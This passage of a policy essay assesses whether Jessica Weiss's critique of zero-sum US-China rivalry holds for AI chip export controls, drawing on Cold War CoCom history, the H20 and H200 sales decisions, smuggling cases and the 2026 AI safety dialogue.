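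More than a dozen prominent Chinese scientists left American posts for jobs in China in 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026). They included Chen Ye, a specialist in semiconductor quality control with nearly two decades in the industry. Returns had been rising since the 2010s, and both American hostility and larger Chinese research budgets contributed to the trend.

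### Costs to American suppliers

A study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in April 2024 concluded that export controls "impose significant costs on domestic firms" that make the technologies Washington wants to protect. Paul Triolo quotes this finding in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, an essay from early 2026. Triolo advises companies on China and technology at a consultancy and contributed to Weiss's collection, so he is not a neutral judge of what the finding means.

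Triolo is most concerned about chipmaking equipment, one of the few parts of the chip industry in which the United States still does much advanced manufacturing. When American toolmakers lose Chinese customers, they have less money for research. Chinese toolmakers win those customers instead, and Triolo says some now compete with American companies outside China.

He also says that American companies now know much less about what Chinese chip plants can do, because the October 2022 rules forced them to withdraw their staff. Having staff in the plants is a chip-industry example of the contact that Weiss thinks the United States needs to detect Chinese advances.

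These losses are real, but they do not prove that the controls go too far, because banning sales of a profitable product almost always costs the seller money. A ban may still be worthwhile if the product would have made a rival's army much stronger. Triolo complains that the government did no cost-benefit analysis of the October 2022 rules and that officials cannot say clearly what the country has gained.

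An audit of domestic costs alone would not fill that gap. Company accounts show lost sales, but nobody can directly observe a weapon that China failed to build. In The Washington Post's *The high cost of failing to contain China* (2024), Pottinger and Gallagher made a similar complaint about another critic, the columnist Fareed Zakaria, saying he had described the risks of countering China without adding up the harm from failing to act. Weiss avoids this mistake in principle, because her test includes risks as well as benefits, but she does not explain how to measure a risk that a control has removed.

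### Why control lists grow

A restriction that passes her test when officials write it may not pass a few years later. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) examines how this happened during the Cold War. The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan coordinated limits on technology sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, which operated from 1949 to 1994.

CoCom's members wanted to restrict military technology and leave other trade alone, but the list grew for three reasons:

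- Civilian and military technology overlapped. In 1976 a Pentagon-backed report recommended controlling the know-how behind products as well as the products themselves, and it argued that even commercial computers made the Soviets better prepared to use advanced technology.
- Washington used controls to punish Soviet behaviour that had little to do with the technology, such as the trial of a dissident.
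- Politicians attacked officials for any sale that seemed to help the Soviet army, so officials found it safer to restrict too much. In the 1980s the Defense Department still insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in shops.

Lind and Mastanduno see the same pressures today. China pursues military-civil fusion, Washington put six Chinese aerospace companies on its Entity List after the 2023 spy-balloon incident, and members of Congress accuse officials of leaving loopholes. A former Biden official told them, "Every day I fought a battle to restrict the size of the yard."

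Longer lists also proved harder to enforce. CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members agreed on a narrow embargo. By the 1970s they were requesting thousands of exceptions a year. Japan's Toshiba at first refused to sell the Soviets advanced milling machines, then agreed after learning that French companies were selling similar ones. The machines helped make Soviet submarines quieter.

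There is some historical evidence that controls can work. A Pentagon official estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Defense Department also calculated that Soviet theft and illegal purchases had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 in about a decade, which suggests that better enforcement would have preserved some of it. Lind and Mastanduno think China will be harder to hold back, because the Soviet economy was bad at using the technology it acquired and China's is good at it.

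### When a longer list is enforcement

Supporters of wider controls have a good reply to the charge of overreach, which is that companies can see from a narrow list exactly what they must change to make a sale legal. Nvidia got round the first chip rule by slowing the rate at which its chips exchanged data. Washington dropped the test for that rate a year later, which extended the rule to more chips without changing its purpose.

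Other additions closed similar gaps. Chinese companies could buy large amounts of high-bandwidth memory until Washington restricted that too. Washington also extended licensing requirements to 43 more countries after several with little chip industry of their own began trading unusual numbers of chips. Lind and Mastanduno count these changes as growth of the yard, though by their own account officials were largely responding to evasion.

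Restricting a redesigned chip that does the same work as a banned one enforces the original decision, but restricting biotechnology, or the older chips used in cars and appliances, is a new decision that needs its own justification.

The restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip falls somewhere between decoupling and targeted restrictions. Nvidia designed the chip to comply with the 2023 limits, and it proved well suited to inference, or running a trained model. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to export it to China. Since the first rules had been aimed mainly at training, this could count either as closing a loophole or as extending the controls to inference.

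Enforcement can also justify expanding the list of controls almost endlessly, because each new limit gives companies a reason to look for another way round it. A longer list means more licence applications for the same officials to check and more trade for allies to give up. A government that wants effective controls therefore has to weigh the gaps in a short list against the weaker enforcement of a long one. The remote-access rule of November 2026 is an attempt to strike this balance, with a size threshold and an exemption for recommender systems.

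### Would she restrict advanced chips?

In the essays and interviews discussed here, Weiss does not say which chips or machines she would restrict, or at what performance limit. In *The Case Against the China Consensus* she accepts that export controls "can protect strategic sectors" and asks for a "rigorous assessment of tradeoffs", with more advice from industry and researchers. This is advice about how to decide, and it has a weakness because the chip companies that know the most about the technology also profit from selling it.

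Her argument rules out holding China back as a reason for a restriction, because she wants both governments to avoid "measures of success that are defined by slowing down or one-upping the other". Sullivan's aim of keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips is hard to reconcile with that. According to Geoffrey Gertz, a former official at Biden's National Security Council, it is also hard to reconcile with a short list of restrictions. In The New York Times' *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (2024), Gertz wrote that the administration's goals of transforming the technology competition and not upsetting the world economy were "inherently in conflict".

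If Washington stopped seeking the largest possible lead over China, a shorter list of restrictions would be easier to defend. By Weiss's test, it could still withhold a chip because of how the Chinese military would use it, as long as the protection outweighed the harm to Americans. But the same chips can train a shopping assistant or help design a weapon, and she has not said how much military risk would justify stopping civilian sales.

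## Does her criticism hold for the AI race?

Weiss doubts that beating China is a good enough aim for American AI policy. But in her main essays and interviews she makes no detailed argument about AI and does not say whether the chip controls should stay. Her general argument works well for dangers that threaten both countries, but it is weaker against the central claim behind the AI race, that the first country to build the most capable AI could keep its lead permanently.

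### What she has said about AI

Weiss raised the subject on 3 April 2026, when she opened a conference at ACF, the institute she directs. Her remarks are in Kaiser Kuo's *The China Debate We're Not Having* (2026). She said people had not looked closely enough at the assumption that the competition is zero-sum. On AI, she described an economy and society reorganising around "this idea of pursuing AI dominance". She asked what success would look like and whether it was enough to "beat China". She also saw a risk of unintended escalation in AI and cyber policy. She was introducing the day's sessions, so she left the answers to the speakers.

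Six days later the Carnegie Endowment released an interview with Weiss, *Should Americans Fear China’s Dominance?* (Chivvis and Weiss, 2026). In the introduction, Carnegie asks whether slowing China's progress benefits Americans or is "a fool's errand", but this is not evidence of her own view. She had come closer to an answer in August 2025, in the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' podcast *Why Beating China Might Be the US' Wrong Focus*. She argued that resilience matters more than dominance and that beating China should not be the ultimate goal, though the Council's summary covers the rivalry in general and does not mention AI.

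On 15 May 2026, as Trump's visit to Beijing ended, the *Financial Times* published Weiss's essay "A Cold Peace Between the US and China Is Good Enough". *Donald Trump's Nixon Moment That Wasn't* (Wright, 2026) quotes her as writing that Trump had "created real breathing room" in the relationship. Thomas Wright, who worked on strategy at Biden's National Security Council, says she wants to abandon strategic competition altogether. He is a critic, and "cold peace" sounds less conciliatory than the position he describes.

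Two days later Weiss debated Matt Pottinger on CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2026). Pottinger said that Trump had to avoid two traps, Chinese investment in the United States and giving China "a leg up on A.I." Weiss broke in to disagree, but she answered only on investment and did not mention chips. She said Chinese companies were often ahead in electric vehicles and robotics, so "just keeping them out isn't the solution to getting ahead".

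The publisher's description of her forthcoming book, reprinted in Columbia SIPA's *What China Wants* (2027), warns against treating "competition as an end in itself" but does not mention AI. This section therefore mostly applies her general argument to AI, using evidence from other people.

### What would winning mean?

American officials often talk as if the race would end. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the AI Race", and Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* includes a clip of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race".

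Weiss judges a policy by whether it brings about conditions Americans want. By that test, having the best AI model is not an achievement in itself. Officials would have to say what the lead is for, such as protecting power grids from attack, and then check whether it had served that purpose.

Several people who take competition with China seriously also doubt that there is one race. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, calls the idea of a single finish line misleading and describes the two countries as AI superpowers on different paths, in a *Foreign Affairs* essay that QOSHE reposted as *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026). In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan contrasts China's several aims with an American obsession with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks.

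Speakers at the ACF conference were divided. In the technology panel, which Kuo published in May, Selina Xu, who leads work on China and AI for the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, said it was unclear whether China was racing towards AGI, or whether it believed that reaching AGI would bring a permanent advantage. Jeff Ding, a political scientist, preferred the term "diffusion marathon", in which the country that best spreads AI through its economy comes out ahead. Mieke Eoyang, a former Pentagon cyber official, thought "rivalry" was the right word, whether or not it should be. In a separate conversation that Kuo recorded, Henry Farrell was surprised that ideas he had met in science fiction, such as the singularity, had become central to the American debate.

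Relative position matters even if the AI race has no finish line. If two armies fight, it matters which has the better AI, even if both will have something better a year later. Weiss's test can account for this only if she accepts that staying ahead of China is sometimes part of what Americans need.

### Risks that both countries share

Xu also said it was unclear whether the United States would be immune to destabilising effects of AI in China. *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* (Singer, 2026) makes the same point about terrorism. A model that makes attacks easier is dangerous whether a company built it in San Francisco or Hangzhou. Zero-sum thinking fits this part of AI policy worst, because an accident or theft at a Chinese laboratory could harm Americans no matter how far ahead their own companies were.

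This does not mean the United States should sell China more chips, because a chip shortage could either raise or lower the risk of a disaster. Suppose each country's AI programme has a 2% chance a year of causing a disaster that harms both, and that the two chances are independent. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is then about 4%. If Chinese developers skip safety tests to catch up and their chance of causing a disaster rises to 5%, the combined chance rises to about 7%. If a shortage of chips instead stops them from building models that could cause such a disaster, the combined chance falls to the American 2%.

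The numbers are invented to illustrate a real choice. Pressure on China makes everyone safer if it prevents dangerous models from being built, and less safe if it makes the people building them careless. A lead could also give American companies time to test their models before a rival forces them to release. Weiss's concern about fear and overreaction is relevant here, though she has not said which effect she expects to be larger.

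### What racing costs at home

Hendrix's *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) is the transcript of a panel at another ACF event on 11 September 2026. Panellist Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) described a data centre in Memphis that had produced "terrible results" for people living nearby. She said that rules to protect them already existed, but that officials had cut short the permitting process in their rush to support AI. She also complained that Americans do not know who is financing the technology.

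Her example fits Weiss's worry that the United States will damage itself to outdo China. But Hendrix had asked the panel to set China aside for a moment, and Duffy blamed haste in general. American AI companies are also racing each other, and they would probably hurry to build data centres even if China had no AI industry.

The race has not always prevented Washington from slowing down, either. A speaker in CFR's *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models, It's About Compute* called 2025 "kind of a dead year for safety", after the Trump administration told a summit in Paris that it wanted to deploy AI quickly. As late as March 2026, the speaker said, officials would have thought it "nuts" that they might try to hold back an American model for safety reasons, but they changed course that spring.

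### The military case for holding on to the lead

Defenders of chip controls base their case on what China might do with the compute. Wright argues that restricting advanced chips has been one way to hinder China's growing military power, and that Trump partly gave this up by approving H200 sales. Wright thinks Xi wants a period of stability to build up strength and then act when he chooses.

Wright's main example is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that American intelligence links to the Chinese state. It has broken into the networks of American water utilities, transport systems and power grids, where it could cause damage during a war over Taiwan. Better AI could help such a group find weaknesses faster and attack more targets at once.

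Compute is also a natural thing to deny China because the United States has so much more of it. In written testimony to Congress in April 2026, Chan described American data centres with hundreds of thousands of AI chips. He wrote that if everything came down to compute and the race to AGI, the United States "would hold the ...". More chips let a country train larger models and run more copies of them, so it can have more AI systems writing software, planning operations or doing research.

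The military argument does not apply to everything on Wright's list. He quotes a former CIA analyst who believes that China already leads in air-to-air missiles, surface-to-air missiles and electronic warfare. China developed those strengths before or during the chip controls, and it did not need the latest AI chips for most of them. The controls are more useful against cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, which depend more on AI.

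### Who supplies the rest of the world?

Another fear is that China will dominate the "AI stack", the layers of technology that an AI service needs, from chips and data centres to models and applications. If companies in other countries build on Chinese layers, China could earn the money, shape the standards and perhaps threaten to cut them off. If the two countries are on different paths, as Kahl describes, the United States could have the best models and still lose most of the customers.

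Chinese developers release many of their models openly, so anyone can download and adapt them. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that this reinforces China's industrial strength, because factories, logistics networks and robot makers can use AI cheaply. The paper also predicts that the AI contest will shape the balance of power for decades.

This is a serious reason for the United States to compete, but it doesn't clearly support chip controls. Weiss argues that technology bans in general strengthen China's domestic suppliers. If that holds for chips, those suppliers may later export. Selling the chips keeps Chinese customers on American technology but also gives them more compute. A government worried about both Chinese supremacy in the stack and Chinese military use of AI has to decide which is the greater danger.

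### Could a short lead become a lasting one?

The hardest argument for Weiss to answer comes from the idea that AI will speed up AI research. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes three beliefs that spread among American officials after the release of ChatGPT:

- short timelines, meaning that AGI was imminent;
- fast takeoff, meaning that it would arrive suddenly;
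- decisive strategic advantage, meaning that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance.

Together they implied that the United States had to do everything it could to stop China from getting there first. Officials could have dismissed this as speculation when ChatGPT appeared in 2022, but by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies and doing a growing share of their research.

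A simple model shows why acceleration matters. Suppose a single number measures each country's AI capability, and China follows the same path as the United States, always six months behind. If capability doubles every *d* months, American AI is 2 to the power of 6/*d* times as capable as Chinese AI.

| Time capability takes to double | American advantage with a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
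| 6 months | 2 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

A lead that hardly matters at today's pace could therefore become enormous if AI greatly sped up research. But China is only six months behind in every row, and it would catch up if progress later levelled off. The lead would last only if the United States used its advantage against China while that advantage was large, or if China fell further behind. A shortage of compute could make China fall further behind, which is why people who accept this argument care so much about chips. Theft of American models, or Chinese developers' skill at copying published methods, would help China keep up.

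Weiss's general argument still applies if the premise is true, because Chinese leaders can read the same table. On CNN she said that China's belief that "time is on China's side" helps deter an attack on Taiwan. If Xi came to think the United States was months away from permanent superiority, waiting would look much worse. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* already describes a "snowball effect", in which tougher American measures lead a cornered China to look for leverage, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. The United States could then lose the race itself. Pottinger told CNN that a Chinese takeover of the island would end any hope of winning in AI.

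Supporters of denial can answer that American restraint would not remove the danger. If the country that wins the race would dominate, each side has a reason to go ahead whatever the other promises, and neither can easily check what is happening inside the other's data centres. Weiss relies on credible assurances, which would be very hard to give here. I think this is the biggest gap in her position on AI.

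### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

By late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones. In a clip that Brookings played in June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was "trailing substantially". The gap doesn't show what the controls achieved, because American companies also had more money and an earlier start.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, is the best-known example for both sides. In January 2025 it released R1, an efficient model close to the American frontier, and many people took this as proof that the controls had failed. R1 shows that Chinese researchers can do a lot with limited compute, but it was a poor test of the stricter rules. DeepSeek reported training the underlying model on about 2,000 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which were legal to sell to China until the rules changed in October 2023. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024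 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money.

China's own chip production is another constraint. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Output has probably grown since then, but in 2026 Beijing left three times Kessler's figure in H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Either it expected Chinese factories to make up the difference soon, or it cared enough about self-reliance to accept slower progress.

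Smuggling makes the effect of the controls harder to measure. *Chips, spies and a lame duck* (Kuo and Kuo, 2026), an interview from mid-November, covers the alleged diversion of restricted Nvidia chips to China through Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Jensen Huang's later testimony that people were smuggling Nvidia computers suggests a wider problem, but one alleged case and one executive's belief cannot show how many chips reached China.

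Chinese companies also rented compute abroad until November, when Washington moved to require licenses for large-scale access. Critics of the controls can say the smuggling and renting show that the rules are being evaded. Supporters can reply that nobody would take such trouble to obtain American chips if Chinese ones were just as good. Both are right, so nobody has yet seen what well-enforced controls would do.

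### The talks of 2026

If Weiss is right that the two countries share interests, AI safety is an obvious one. PBS News' *As China and U.S. compete for AI dominance* (2026) reported before the September summit that both governments were worried about it. Palmer (2026) was pessimistic in *Why Trump and Xi Won't Cooperate on AI Safety*, arguing that the two leaders had fundamentally different ideas about the technology and how to regulate it. ChinaFile's *What to Watch at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) reported that the participants and agenda for a dialogue on AI risk were still unsettled a week before the summit.

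The two leaders launched the dialogue at the White House on 24 September. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) noted that they left the technology competition unresolved. They discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Bessent said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included this.

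Controls and talks have therefore gone on together, even in November, when Washington introduced its rule on remote access. This overlap counts against any claim that chip controls make cooperation on AI impossible, though Weiss has not made so strong a claim. It doesn't show that the talks will succeed, and the two governments have yet to publish a commitment that either could verify.

### What evidence would decide the matter?

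The H200 sales partly test whether a lack of compute is holding China back. If Chinese companies that received the chips narrow the gap with American models over the next year and those without them do not, the case for denying China chips becomes stronger. If companies using Chinese chips also keep pace, the controls are achieving little, and the harms that Weiss worries about become harder to justify.

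Researchers can also track how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. If Chinese developers keep matching American models within months, even as AI takes over more of the research, a permanent lead would look unlikely, and how each country uses AI would matter more than which had it first. A growing lag would be good evidence for denying China chips, but it would also make a desperate Chinese response more likely, so Weiss's concern about Taiwan would remain.

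The most useful evidence on safety would be how Chinese companies test their models when chips are short. If they cut tests to save compute, that would support her view that pressure on a rival can make both sides less safe. If they tested as carefully as before but released dangerous capabilities later, the controls would have given everyone more time.

The dialogue could show whether Beijing will accept inspections or limits on AI while the controls remain. If Beijing will, Washington does not need to trade chips for safety. If Beijing insists on easier access to chips first, the conditional approach that Weiss recommends would face the objection that Washington cannot take back chips once they are sold.
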